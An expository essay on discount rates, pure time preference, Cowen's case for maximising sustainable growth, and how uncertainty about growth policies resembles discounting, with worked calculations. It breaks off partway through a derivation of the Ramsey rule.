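# Uncertainty about which policies sustain long-run growth as a reason to discount the future

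## What is a discount rate, and why does long-run growth make it matter?

A discount rate is the percentage by which the weight given to a benefit falls for each year it is delayed. Governments and companies use one to compare costs and benefits that arrive at different dates, such as the cost of building a dam this year and the value of the electricity it will produce over the next sixty years. The exact rate makes little difference for a project that runs for only a few years, but over a century or more it can determine whether the benefits outweigh the costs.

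If a reform permanently raises a country's growth rate, the gap between incomes with and without the reform widens every year, and most of the gain goes to people who are not yet born. If they count as much as people alive today, the reform seems worth almost any sacrifice now. But economists disagree about which policies permanently raise growth, and about whether any do. That uncertainty looks like a reason to give the distant gains less weight, much as a discount rate does. Whether it really is like a discount rate depends on what a discount rate is and on the different things people use it to express.

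### Discount factors and discount rates

A discount factor is the weight given today to one unit of benefit at a future date. With a constant discount rate r, the factor for a benefit t years away is 1/(1 + r)^t. At 5%, a benefit next year counts for 1/1.05, or about 95%, of its full value, and each further year reduces the factor by the same proportion. The table gives the factors for three rates and, in brackets, the number of future benefits equal to one benefit today.

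| Years ahead | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.74 (1.3) | 0.41 (2.4) | 0.23 (4.3) |
| 100 | 0.37 (2.7) | 0.052 (19.2) | 0.0076 (131.5) |
| 500 | 0.0069 (145) | 0.00000038 (2.6 million) | 0.000000000025 (39 billion) |

The bracketed figures come from the economist Tyler Cowen's *Caring about the Distant Future* (2007), which uses them to show the effect of discounting at a constant rate. At 5% a year, one death 200 years from now counts as much as 131.5 deaths 300 years from now. The discount factors for 1% and 5% differ by a factor of about three after 30 years and about 270 million after 500 years.

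Governments have used rates higher than any in the table. Kenneth Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, recalls that the United States applied a 10% rate to public investment for twenty years, until a 1992 revision cut it to 7%. At 10%, a dollar of benefit fifty years away is worth less than one cent today, and Arrow concludes that nobody using that rate would be seriously interested in slowing climate change unless they expected a catastrophe. He also doubts that any reasoning could settle whether to use 4% or 5%, yet a dollar fifty years away is worth 14 cents today at 4% and only 9 cents at 5%.

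### Three reasons to count a later benefit for less

In *Choosing the Future*, Millner and Heal (2021) define the social discount rate as the rate at which the social value of a small change in consumption declines as the change moves further into the future. This definition doesn't specify why the value declines, and people who argue about discounting often have different reasons in mind.

Pure time preference, written δ, is the part of a discount rate that gives well-being less weight only because it comes later. Suppose one person alive now and another alive in a hundred years would suffer equally from the same illness. A positive δ gives the later person's suffering less weight, although the two cases differ only in timing. In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen reports that the climate economist William Nordhaus adopted a δ of 1.5% a year.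 At that rate, well-being a century from now counts 23% as much as well-being today.

A separate reason to discount is that we expect future people to be richer, and an extra hundred dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Economists write η (eta) for how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as people get richer. At η = 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of their next dollar. So if growth makes later generations better off, an extra dollar adds less to their well-being, and even someone who cares about all generations equally will give that dollar less weight. The Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg, adds this allowance, ηg, to pure time preference, δ, where g is the growth rate. Arrow calls the allowance "fairly uncontroversial". It applies only to goods, so a future person's wealth is no reason to care less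 about their pain.

Risk is a separate reason to discount, since a benefit today is certain and one in a hundred years may never arrive. Nicholas Stern, Nordhaus's opponent in the climate debate, rejects pure time preference as ethically indefensible and keeps only 0.1% a year in its place, to account for the chance that humanity dies out. That rate alone gives a benefit a century away a weight of 0.90. Economists use the same symbol, δ, for Stern's 0.1% and Nordhaus's 1.5%, although Nordhaus's figure is for pure time preference rather than extinction risk. Cowen accepts discounting for risk but objects to using time as a proxy for it, because past a certain forecasting horizon the risk may hardly increase as the years add up.

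Many economists prefer to base the social discount rate on market returns. A dollar invested at 5% becomes about 131 dollars after a century, so a public project that turns one dollar into fifty over the same period wastes money. Millner and Heal describe a long-standing split between economists who take this approach and those who derive the rate from an explicit ethical model. Cowen accepts the market argument for money but not for well-being, since well-being can't be invested to produce more of it later. Arrow adds that even the market approach need not produce a high rate, since an investor who bought only short-term US Treasury bills between 1889 and 1978 earned an average real return of 1%.

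### The case against pure time preference

In their 1992 essay *Against the Social Discount Rate*, Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to imagine turning twenty-one and learning that they will soon die of cancer because one evening Cleopatra wanted a second helping of dessert. Over 2,000 years, a discount rate of only 1% makes one unit of Cleopatra's pleasure count as much as more than 400 million units of well-being today. They argued that a later cost is no less real when it arrives than an earlier one.

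Lowering the rate postpones the difficulty but does not remove it. At any constant positive rate, one life today outweighs a million lives far enough in the future, and further still it outweighs the survival of the whole human race. One life begins to outweigh a million after about 1,390 years at a rate of 1%, and after about 13,800 years at 0.1%.

Defenders of time preference often start from ordinary impatience. People want good things soon and put off unpleasant ones. Cowen replies that impatience, rational or not, belongs to a person who has to wait. Great-great-grandchildren who do not yet exist are not waiting for anything, so they have no impatience for a policy to respect. Medieval peasants also gained nothing by being born before people alive now.

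These examples rest on the principle that a difference in moral weight needs a morally relevant difference between people, and date of birth does not seem to be one. Frank Ramsey, who worked out the mathematics of optimal saving in 1928, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Roy Harrod called it "a polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion". Arrow collects both remarks, and similar ones from A. C. Pigou and Robert Solow, before arguing against them. Some critics of utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total well-being they produce, share the view that Arrow disputes. John Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism in the twentieth century, also rejected pure time preference.

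Cowen adds a vivid but weaker argument from physics. Astronauts who travel close to the speed of light and return will land in the distant future, having aged only a little. A constant discount rate on calendar time implies that the faster they fly, the less their safe landing matters. A defender of discounting could measure the delay by the astronauts' own clocks instead. The example therefore counts more against a rate tied to Earth's calendar than against the idea that nearness in time might matter.

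Public opinion supports the philosophers less than they sometimes suppose. In *Time discounting, consistency, and special obligations*, Harry Lloyd (2021) revisits a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick that critics of discounting often cite. In it, 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution next year and a death from pollution in 100 years were equally bad. But Frederick also asked how many lives a programme would have to save a century from now to match one that saves 100 lives this year. The median answer was 324, equivalent to a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. Frederick suspected that some respondents doubted whether the distant lives would be saved. If so, part of the 1.2% reflects risk, but we can't tell from the answers how much.

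### The reply from those who discount

The most serious defence of pure time preference accepts the principle of equal treatment and is based on what that principle would require.

Building on work by Tjalling Koopmans, Arrow considers a world that lasts forever and lives on a constant supply of goods that nobody can store. Only the first generation can invest, and each unit it gives up provides a small extra amount α in every later period. The first generation's loss is finite, but infinitely many generations gain. Without time preference, therefore, a larger investment would be better than any investment short of the first generation's entire income. Arrow finds this unacceptable, and so would most people.

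No real investment is open to only one generation, so Arrow turns to a standard model in which every generation can invest on the same terms and output is always proportional to capital. Utility is U(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η) with η above 1, so it rises towards a ceiling of zero as consumption c grows. Ramsey had shown that, without time preference, the best plan sets saving times marginal utility equal to the shortfall of utility from its ceiling. Marginal utility is c^(−η) and the shortfall is c^(1−η)/(η−1), so saving must equal c/(η−1). Income is consumption plus saving, so the share saved is 1/η. The published estimates Arrow relies on put η at 1.5 or less, which means that without time preference every generation should save at least two thirds of its income.

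Arrow calls that "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation", and concludes that δ must be positive, very tentatively about 1%.

A modest discount rate does not lower the model's saving share enough to make it realistic. With a positive δ, the best saving share in the same model becomes (α − δ)/(ηα), where α is now yearly output per unit of capital. If α is 5% and η is 1.5, Arrow's δ of 1% lowers the share from 67% to 53%, which is still far more than any population would accept. Getting it down to 25% takes a δ of a little over 3%, and at that rate one death today counts for as much as about 22 deaths a century from now. Raising η to 4 while keeping δ at zero also gives 25%. The extreme result is also partly due to the model's assumption that extra capital never runs into diminishing returns.

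A more basic objection is that limiting how much one generation must sacrifice doesn't require valuing the lives of later generations less. People commonly think that nobody has to give nearly everything to strangers, without thinking that strangers matter less. Arrow partly agrees, and ends the lecture by proposing that each generation may favour itself over all the others while giving the others equal weight among themselves. Since no generation controls what the next one does, their choices form a kind of game, and Arrow notes that the outcome looks roughly as if everyone had discounted at a constant rate. That may well be right as a prediction of behaviour, but it gives nobody a reason to value the thirtieth generation below the tenth.

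Mogensen defends time preference by appeal to kinship. Parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, somewhat less about grandchildren, and less still about later descendants. When all of humanity decides together, as it does on climate policy, the next generation consists of the group's own children, and later generations are more distant relatives. Parfit had objected that this extra concern can fade to nothing but cannot turn negative, so a remote descendant never counts for less than a living stranger. Mogensen accepts that the rate must therefore decline over time. Under that limit, a constant rate of 1.5% a year over 500 years would mean valuing one living family member above 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen thinks the comparison with strangers is much weaker when the whole world acts as one group, but the extra concern for kin still shrinks with each generation,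 leaving the ordinary concern that any person is due.

Lloyd goes further and holds that nearness in time by itself strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. The argument starts from a case in which someone can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other 6,000 people in seventy years. Many of the people Lloyd asked would save the 5,000. Yet Lloyd also holds that a plausible discount factor must level off above zero.

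That concession matters for growth because, if the weight on future well-being levels off at, say, one tenth, a gain that lasts long enough without shrinking still outweighs any fixed loss today. Only a rate that stays positive forever, like Arrow's 1%, shrinks the weight on the distant future toward zero. The philosophical defences of time preference do not support such a rate. The argument from excessive sacrifice does, but it concerns how much anyone can demand of the living.

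### Level effects, growth effects and compounding

Some economic policies come close to Koopmans's example, artificial as it sounds. Cowen uses light bulbs to illustrate how beneficial policies differ in the way their gains spread over time. Making every existing bulb brighter for one year gives a temporary gain. Inventing a bulb that burns longer gives a lasting gain. Founding a laboratory that speeds up the discovery of better bulbs raises the rate of improvement.

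The longer-lasting bulb has a level effect, meaning that it raises income once and growth then continues at the old rate. The laboratory has a growth effect, which is a lasting change in the growth rate, so the gap from the old path keeps widening. Without either, an economy with an income of 100 that grows at 2% a year would reach 122 after ten years and 724 after a hundred.

- Level effect: income jumps to 110 at once, then grows at 2%. It reaches 134 after 10 years and 797 after 100.
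- Growth effect: income stays at 100 at first, then grows at 3%. It reaches 134 after 10 years and 1,922 after 100.

After a decade, both policies have raised income by about 10%. After a century, the policy that raised the level of income still adds 10%, while the one that raised the growth rate has made income 2.7 times what it would otherwise have been.

Cowen calculates that one extra percentage point of annual growth makes a society three times as rich as it would otherwise have been after 110.4 years. Two extra points take 55.5 years, and five take 22.5. The first figure is ln 3/ln 1.01, which assumes that the ratio between the two incomes grows by exactly 1% a year. If one society grows at 3% and the other at 2%, the ratio grows slightly more slowly, and tripling takes about 113 years. Cowen's historical example is the United States, which would have been no richer than Mexico in 1990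 if it had grown one percentage point less each year since 1870.

The discount rate strongly affects which policy looks better. If we discount the extra income from each policy at a rate r and add it up over all future years, the level effect is worth an amount proportional to 10/(r − 0.02), and the growth effect an amount proportional to 100/(r − 0.03) − 100/(r − 0.02). The ratio of the second to the first is 0.1/(r − 0.03). At a discount rate of 10%, the growth effect is worth only 1.4 times as much as the level effect, so a government might reasonably prefer whichever policy was cheaper or more certain to work. At 5% the growth effect is worth five times as much, at 4% ten times, and at 3.1% a hundred times. At 3% or below, the sum for the growth effect has no limit.

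These sums are in money, and an extra dollar adds less well-being for people who are already rich. Measuring well-being instead weakens the result but does not reverse it, at least under logarithmic utility. In that case, the level effect adds the same amount of well-being every year, while the growth effect adds an amount that rises in proportion to the time elapsed. If δ is zero, both totals grow without limit, and the growth effect's lead keeps widening.

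### Cowen's argument for maximising growth

Cowen set out the case in the 2007 article and expanded it in a 2018 book, *Stubborn Attachments*. The case starts from an old problem in economics. Almost every policy helps some people and hurts others, and economists have no agreed method for weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Cost-benefit analysis tests whether the winners could in principle compensate the losers, but in practice they hardly ever do.

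Cowen argues that weighing gains against losses is easy when comparing societies of very different wealth. In *The Case for the Longer Term*, a 2019 summary of the book, he observes that life in Denmark today is better for virtually everyone than it was in 1930. When a policy makes that large a difference to the future, judging it does not require fine distinctions about who gains and who loses. Given enough time, even a small difference in growth rates compounds into a gap that large. If nobody may discount well-being merely because it comes later, the gap matters even if it takes a long time to appear. Cowen applies this rule only to well-being, and still considers it appropriate for a company to discount cash flows when choosing its investments.

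Cowen turns this thought into a decision rule with an overtaking criterion. W(aₜ) is well-being in year t on path a, and W(âₜ) is well-being in the same year on a rival path â. Path a is better if, after some year, its running total of well-being from the start always exceeds the running total on path â. A policy can therefore begin with losses and still be better, provided that later gains make up for them and its total then stays ahead.

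Suppose a reform cuts everyone's consumption by a fifth for ten years and permanently raises growth from 2% to 3%. With logarithmic utility and without discounting, cumulative utility is lower with the reform at first, but overtakes the total without it in year 21 and stays ahead. If the reform raises growth by only 0.1 percentage points, this happens in year 67. Any permanent increase in growth eventually makes up for the temporary loss, and the size of the increase affects only how long that takes.

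Economists usually state the criterion for an infinite future, which creates paradoxes. In some versions the present counts for nothing, because a gain that only people alive now enjoy doesn't change how paths rank in the long run. Cowen instead requires the better path to stay ahead for "long enough", perhaps fifty or two hundred years with no end to its lead in sight. He also ranks an earlier overtaking above a later one, and counts a gain for the present when the later years are equal.

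Cowen uses this to derive the Principle of Growth, that political choices should maximise the rate of sustainable economic growth. Three qualifications make it less crude than it sounds. First, growth has to last, which rules out a rapid programme that ends in upheaval. Cowen's example is the Shah of Iran's forced modernisation. Second, inviolable human rights limit what a government may do in pursuit of growth, although Cowen does not say how far those rights extend. Third, the principle concerns growth in something broader than gross domestic product (GDP) as statisticians now measure it.

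The broader measure, called Wealth Plus in the book, includes leisure, household work and the quality of the environment. A Cato Institute review notes that Income Plus would be a more accurate name, since wealth is a stock and GDP is a flow. An eighteen-hour working day might raise measured GDP, but it would lower Wealth Plus once lost leisure and exhaustion were counted. The wider the measure, the easier it is to agree that more of it is better, but the harder it is to find out whether a given policy has raised its growth rate.

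Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, people today should accept somewhat slower growth than the maximum in order to consume somewhat more, because future people will be richer and will need the extra consumption less. Cowen would instead judge a policy only by whether it raises or lowers growth. For instance, redistribution from rich to poor should go as far as it increases sustainable growth, by feeding and educating people who would otherwise produce little, but no further. Cowen presents the principle as a practical guide for policy and does not claim that it survives every philosophical counterexample.

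The argument assumes that greater wealth makes people better off, but surveys of reported happiness raise doubts about this. Above an income of roughly $10,000 per person, people in richer countries do not report being much happier. Cowen thinks this is because people in rich countries have a higher standard for calling themselves "happy". In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), he says Kenyans report being fairly satisfied with their health care because they are used to a lower standard. He adds that surveys leave out people who died because the medicine they needed had not been invented. His point about the dead is a good one, but his point about the word "happy" is harder to test, because it could explain almost any finding that reported happiness does not rise with income.

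Another objection is that wealth is good but the future may not need still more of it. Joshua Kim of Dartmouth, responding to Cowen, noted that compounding will make today's grandchildren much richer than their grandparents even under mediocre policies, and thought this left room to share more with the poor now. The mathematics can support him if η is above 1 and the economy would grow anyway. The extra well-being from a boost to growth then eventually shrinks each year, and its total over all time is finite even when δ is zero, so a large enough sacrifice now can outweigh it. Cowen concedes part of this point, writing that a utilitarian has only "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth beyond a threshold of comfort. The strong case for growth rests on other values that wealth supports, such as creativity and discovery, and on the view that their returns do not diminish in the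 same way.

All of these calculations assume that the boost to growth is certain. In the ten-year sacrifice example, the loss of a fifth of consumption is certain, but the reform breaks even in year 21 only if the extra point of growth occurs and lasts. Cowen admits that economists know much more about which policies damage growth than about which raise it. What happens to the argument if nobody knows which policies raise growth?

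## When does doubt about a growth policy act like a discount rate?

The simplest response to doubt about a growth policy is to weight its gains by the chance that they arrive. A gain with a one-in-fifty chance then counts one fiftieth as much as a certain one. Someone who weights distant gains this way may value them the same as someone who discounts them for being distant. Philosophers who reject pure time preference have therefore had to explain how the two practices differ.

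### Discounting for probability instead of time

Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983) examines six arguments for discounting future well-being. One of them, the Argument from Probability, holds that later effects should count for less because they are less likely to occur. Parfit thought this confused the reliability of a prediction with the importance of the event. Predictions about the distant future are often less reliable, but that is no reason to care less about the predicted events if they do happen.

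Parfit's example is radiation that escapes and kills people. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for as much as about 285 million deaths in 400 years. (Parfit's own figure, more than a billion, is too high.) We might still have good reason to worry less about an escape in 400 years, because people may have found a medical treatment or some other defence by then. A great optimist might think deaths from the later escape are hundreds of millions of times less likely. That would justify ignoring those deaths, but they would matter just as much if they happened.

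Parfit called this kind of weighting a "probabilistic discount rate" and argued against replacing it with a discount rate on time. The replacement would misdescribe what we believe, because it treats unlikely harms as unimportant. It can also give wrong answers, because predictions do not become less likely to be true by a fixed percentage each year. Some become more likely to be true for later dates, such as the prediction that a particular bridge will have collapsed, which is probably false for next year but very likely true for the year 3000.

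Cowen agrees, and adds that discounting for risk supports concern for the distant future. People try to make the world safer because they care about future disasters.

*Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (Mintz-Woo 2019) defends using a discount rate. The discount factor for a future year is the probability that a policy still makes its intended difference in that year. We can count a gain for less today and still believe that it will matter fully if it arrives. Similarly, a coin toss that pays £10 or nothing is worth £5 beforehand, although it never pays £5.

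An economist can compare two policies by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products for each policy. If an event such as human extinction is equally likely under both policies, and leaves the world in an equally good or bad state whichever policy came before it, it adds the same amount to both sums and cancels out. The choice of policy still matters in the remaining outcomes, whose combined probability is below one. The economist can therefore leave the event out of the model, multiply later benefits by that combined probability, and get the same ranking as from the full sums. Mintz-Woo notes that economists have known about this equivalence since at least 1965, when Menahem Yaari published on it.

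This largely answers Parfit's complaint that a rate misdescribes our beliefs, provided everyone remembers what the rate stands for. His complaint that a rate gives wrong answers still stands, because the shortcut works only under certain conditions. The probability of the event must not depend on the policy, and the event must erase the whole difference the policy makes. For the rate to be constant, the chance that this difference survives must also fall by the same proportion every year. Mintz-Woo accepts that no large policy meets these conditions perfectly. How closely a growth policy meets them depends on what could go wrong with it.

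### A policy that adds a tenth of a point to growth

Suppose a policy costs 1% of one year's consumption and, if it works, permanently raises the yearly growth rate by Δ = 0.1 percentage points, for example from 2% to 2.1%. With continuous compounding, the proportional gain in consumption after t years is exp(Δt) − 1, whatever the baseline growth rate. The gain is 1.0% after ten years, 10.5% after a hundred and 172% after a thousand.

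Continuous compounding changes the discount factor from 1/(1 + r)^t to exp(−rt), which simplifies the algebra and makes little difference at low rates. If the factor after t years is F, the average discount rate over those years is −ln(F)/t.

If the policy is certain to work, its benefits far outweigh the sacrifice. With logarithmic utility and no pure time preference, the boost adds Δt to utility in year t, for a total of ΔT²/2 over the first T years. Giving up 1% of one year's consumption lowers utility by about 0.01, and the gains make up for this loss in four and a half years.

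A policy this cheap passes almost any test, so it helps to also consider a much more expensive one, the ten-year sacrifice of a fifth of consumption from the previous section. That policy breaks even in year 67 if its 0.1-point boost to growth is certain and permanent.

### Case 1: the policy may never work

Economists might be wrong about the policy. Cowen imagines someone whose preferred idea for raising growth has a 2% chance of being right, while each alternative has a 1% chance. He concludes that this person should not be dogmatic about the idea, even though it is the best one available.

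Let p be the chance that the policy works, and suppose for now that it has no effect on growth if it fails. The expected gain after t years is then p × [exp(Δt) − 1]. With p = 2%, the expected gain is 0.21% after a hundred years and 3.4% after a thousand, compared with 10.5% and 172% if the policy were certain to work.

A 2% chance of success multiplies a policy's expected gain by 0.02 at every date, so no single discount rate can represent it. Multiplying by 0.02 is equivalent to discounting at 39% a year over ten years, 3.9% over a hundred years, and 0.39% over a thousand. An official who used a rate of 3.9% would be right only for year 100. Gains in year 30 would count about 15 times too much, and gains in year 300 about 2,500 times too little.

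If the boost to growth would last forever, multiplying the gain by any fixed probability p above zero delays the point at which the policy breaks even but never prevents it. The total gain over T years rises with the square of T, so the time to break even lengthens by a factor of 1/√p, which is about seven when p is 2%. The cheap policy then takes nearly 32 years to break even instead of four and a half, and the ten-year sacrifice takes until about year 472 instead of year 67.

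The assumption that a failed policy does nothing is generous. Suppose instead that a policy has a 2% chance of adding 0.1 points to growth and a 3% chance of subtracting 0.1 points. With logarithmic utility, its expected effect is negative in every future year, and the expected harm keeps growing. A discount factor could not produce that result, since it can shrink a gain but cannot turn it into a loss. (Doubt about the size of Δ, as opposed to its existence, needs separate treatment.)

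### Case 2: the whole gain may disappear

A policy can also raise growth for decades and still have no lasting effect. A war might destroy what the extra growth built, or a revolution might abolish the institutions behind it. Cowen considers this the weakest point of *Stubborn Attachments*. He worries that progress may be mean-reverting, so that improvements are temporary.

Suppose each year there is a chance λ that the gain disappears and consumption returns to the path it would have followed without the policy. The gain survives for t years with probability exp(−λt), so the expected gain is exp(−λt) × [exp(Δt) − 1]. The factor exp(−λt) is exactly the discount factor for a constant rate of λ.

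The same mathematics applies to an animal that stores food others might raid, or a lender whose borrower might default. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016) use these examples in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* to explain why a constant risk of loss leads to exponential discounting. They note that the lender should charge an interest rate that matches the risk of default.

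With λ = 2%, the gain from our policy has a 13.5% chance of lasting a century. The expected gain peaks at 1.9% around year 51, then falls to 1.4% in year 100 and 0.003% in year 500.

The expected proportional gains over all future years add up to Δ/[λ(λ − Δ)], or about 2.6 years' worth of consumption. If the policy costs 1% of one year's consumption, a 0.4% chance of success is enough to justify it. But the total is finite, and a large enough sacrifice can exceed it. With logarithmic utility, the ten-year sacrifice breaks even around year 190 when λ is 2%, and never does when λ is above about 2.1%. Unlike a small chance of success alone, a risk of losing everything can therefore defeat the argument for growth.

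Tarsney (2019), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, puts both kinds of doubt into one formula. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. In Tarsney's model, an action raises the probability that the far future begins in some good state by an amount p, and events that cancel this difference arrive at a constant rate r. The action's expected value is p times the sum of the good state's value over all later years, with year t weighted by exp(−rt), the chance that no cancelling event has yet occurred. Here too, p reduces the value of every year by the same proportion, while r, as Tarsney points out, amounts to an exponential discount. Tarsney's example is spending $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction, with a deliberately low estimate for p of two in a hundred trillion.

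Some of the cancelling events in the model are good news: the action stops making a difference because the desired state would have come about anyway. For example, suppose a government pays for a discovery that someone else would have made twenty years later. After those twenty years, the country may be no richer than it would have been without the programme. Nobody has suffered a loss, but λ has to include the chance that the policy's gain ends this way.

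But λ should not include ordinary unpredictability. In a note to the published version, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), Tarsney imagines a society whose moral values improve or worsen at random, with equal probability in each period. Moving that society one step up today leaves it one step higher, on average, at every later date. Similarly, booms and recessions make income in 2100 hard to predict, but if they affect the economy equally with and without the policy, they don't change the proportional gain from the policy.

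The same note excludes growth-boosting policies from the model because they do not put the world into a lasting state it would otherwise have missed. In the version of the model where humanity settles other stars, value grows roughly with the cube of time, so any constant discount rate above zero eventually outpaces it. A growth boost instead compounds exponentially, so the expected proportional gain shrinks toward zero only if λ is greater than Δ. With logarithmic utility, the gain in well-being grows linearly, and even a very small λ eventually shrinks it toward zero.

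The rate λ also depends on the policy. Some ways of speeding up growth, like the Shah of Iran's forced modernisation, may increase the risk of losing it. That breaks Mintz-Woo's condition that the probability of the event must not depend on the policy. A government could still value each policy using exp(−λt) with that policy's own λ, but it could not apply one λ to all of them, as it would with an ordinary discount rate.

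### Case 3: the boost may end while past gains stay

It is extreme to assume that all gains are lost. For example, a research programme may stop producing new ideas after thirty years, but its earlier ideas remain in use. Let λ now be the yearly chance that the boost ends but past gains remain.

To find the expected gain, we can add up what each year is expected to contribute:

- The boost is still running in year s with probability exp(−λs).
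- If it is, consumption is already exp(Δs) times what it would have been without the policy, and the boost adds Δ × exp(Δs) to that ratio during the year.
- The expected addition is the product of the two, Δ × exp(−(λ − Δ)s).

Summing these additions from year 0 to year t gives

expected gain = Δ/(λ − Δ) × [1 − exp(−(λ − Δ)t)].

When λ is greater than Δ, the exponential term shrinks towards zero and the expected gain approaches Δ/(λ − Δ). With Δ = 0.1% and λ = 2%, this limit is 0.001/0.019, or 5.3%. The expected gain is 2.3% after thirty years and 4.5% after a hundred, and it has almost reached the limit by year 300. A boost with a 2% yearly chance of ending lasts fifty years on average, and fifty years of extra growth at 0.1% come to about 5%. The exact limit is slightly higher because the boosts that last longest also compound the most.

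Doubt changes the policy's expected effect from a growth effect to a level effect. A government that adopts the policy should expect, on average, a single rise in income of about 5%, spread over several decades, instead of the promised ever-widening gap.

If λ equals Δ, the expected gain is Δt, which grows linearly. If λ is smaller than Δ, the expected gain grows exponentially. For that to happen under our policy, the boost would have to last more than a thousand years on average. A boost of a full percentage point would have to last more than a hundred years on average. Evidence on how long such effects last therefore matters most for the policies with the largest claimed effects.

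The unlimited growth comes from rare cases where the boost lasts very long and makes people extremely rich. Logarithmic utility gives those riches less weight, so the expected gain in utility levels off at Δ/λ for every λ above zero. This kind of doubt therefore always produces a level effect on well-being, though a very large one if λ is tiny.

A gradual version of Cowen's worry has almost the same result. Suppose the boost never ends, but each year the economy loses 2% of the accumulated gap. A boost of 0.1 points then widens the gap only until it reaches 5%, where the yearly loss is also 0.1 points.

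This case can be expressed as a discount rate, but the rate falls as the horizon lengthens. Dividing the expected gain by the gain from a certain, permanent boost gives an average rate of just under 1% over the first decade, 0.85% over a century and 0.35% over a thousand years. In the very long run, the rate approaches Δ, here 0.1%, which is just enough to cancel the compounding of a permanent boost. Mintz-Woo's shortcut does not apply, because people remain richer after the boost ends than they would have been without it.

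Because those gains last, any sacrifice is eventually repaid, however large, at least without pure time preference. The ten-year sacrifice breaks even around year 86 when λ is 2%. If λ were 10%, so that the boost lasted only ten years on average, the sacrifice would still break even after about 233 years.

### The three cases compared

The table uses Δ = 0.1 points throughout. The break-even years are for the ten-year sacrifice with logarithmic utility and no pure time preference.

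| | Certain and permanent | Case 1: may never work (p = 2%) | Case 2: whole gain may disappear (λ = 2%) | Case 3: boost may end, past gains kept (λ = 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain in year t | exp(Δt) − 1 | p[exp(Δt) − 1] | exp(−λt)[exp(Δt) − 1] | Δ/(λ − Δ) × [1 − exp(−(λ − Δ)t)] |
| Year 30 | 3.0% | 0.06% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Year 100 | 10.5% | 0.21% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Year 500 | 65% | 1.3% | 0.003% | 5.3% |
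| Year 1,000 | 172% | 3.4% | below 0.000001% | 5.3% |
| Average discount rate over 100 years | 0 | 3.9% | 2% | 0.85% |
| Average discount rate over 1,000 years | 0 | 0.39% | 2% | 0.35% |
| Break-even year | 67 | 472 | 190 | 86 |

If a policy has only a 2% chance of working, that reduces its expected gain far more in the first century than a 2% yearly risk of losing the gain would. The two reduce it equally in year 196, and after that the yearly risk reduces it more.

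Real policies face several of these doubts at once. If our cheap policy has only a 2% chance of working, and its boost has a 2% yearly chance of ending with past gains kept, the expected gain levels off at 0.11%. The policy then repays its cost in about 35 years, compared with nearly 32 if the boost were certain to last, so the possibility that the boost ends adds little. That possibility would matter more than the low chance of working if the policy were expensive and needed centuries to pay off.

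The philosopher John Broome recommends listing the possible outcomes with their probabilities, rather than folding such doubts into a discount rate, so that everyone can see what the calculation assumes. Mintz-Woo agrees that this would be ideal, but replies that a discount rate lets the analyst avoid putting a value on outcomes such as human extinction. That is an advantage when the danger is a catastrophe that would make every policy irrelevant. It is less useful for growth policies, where the main doubts are whether the boost exists and how long it lasts, because a constant rate represents neither correctly.

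### Uncertain rewards and uncertain hazards

Research on patience in biology, psychology and economics has led to a related distinction between how fast a reward grows and how fast it is discounted. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, describe the choice between a sooner and a later reward with two functions of time, the size of the reward, which usually grows with waiting, and a discount function, which falls. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the reward grows faster than the discount function falls. Because only the difference between the two rates matters, someone who sees only the decision cannot tell slow growth in the reward from a high discount rate.

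Tannira and Bettencourt then add uncertainty to each function separately. For an uncertain reward, they assume that resources grow at an average rate g but fluctuate randomly with volatility σ. Someone with risk aversion η (the same η as in the Ramsey rule) values such a reward as if it grew for certain at g − ησ²/2. If η is 1 and σ is 20% a year, the fluctuations take two percentage points off the growth rate. A hazard is a risk of never collecting the reward. A known, constant hazard adds to the discount rate, but when the hazard is uncertain, averaging over its possible values gives a discount rate that declines as the delay gets longer.

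Their rule gives very different results for our three cases. Multiplying a reward by a fixed p does not change how fast it grows, so a 98% chance of failure affects whether a policy is worth its cost but not whether a later reward from it is worth waiting for. The risk that the whole gain disappears is a hazard, and adds λ to the discount rate every year. The risk that the boost ends, with past gains kept, slows the growth of the reward. In year 100, the gain from a certain and permanent boost grows by 1.05% a year, while the expected gain from one with a 2% yearly chance of ending grows by 0.33%. That slowdown has the same effect on the decision as a discount rate of 0.72%.

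None of these reductions depends on disliking risk, because the expected gains in the table are plain averages, which even someone indifferent to risk would use. But Tannira and Bettencourt's penalty of ησ²/2 disappears when η is zero. An appraisal could include both the reductions and the penalty, as long as it doesn't count the same uncertainty twice.

Tannira and Bettencourt recommend that researchers measure the growth of rewards separately from hazards, instead of inferring a single discount rate from people's choices. Growth policies need the same separation, because evidence that a policy works may reveal little about how long its effects last. A study showing that a reform raised growth for ten years would greatly increase p. But a boost has a 99% chance of lasting ten years if λ is 0.1%, and an 82% chance if λ is 2%, so the study would barely help distinguish a boost that lasts a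 thousand years on average from one that lasts fifty.

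## How does this doubt differ from the discounting in the Ramsey rule?

The Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg, gives a discount rate for benefits that are certain to arrive. It discounts them for any pure time preference (δ) and because the recipients will be richer than people today and need them less (ηg). Doubt about a growth policy concerns whether the benefits will arrive at all. An appraisal may have to allow for both, but the discount for wealth is much smaller for a growth policy than the rule implies.

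### Deriving the rule

Suppose a project takes one dollar from the average person today and returns exp(rt) dollars to the average person in t years. To find the return that makes the exchange just worthwhile, we compare the well-being lost now with the well-being gained later.

- If consumption today is c₀, losing a dollar lowers utility by c₀^(−η).
- After t years of growth at g, consumption is c₀ × exp(gt), so an extra dollar adds only c₀^(−η) × exp(−ηgt).
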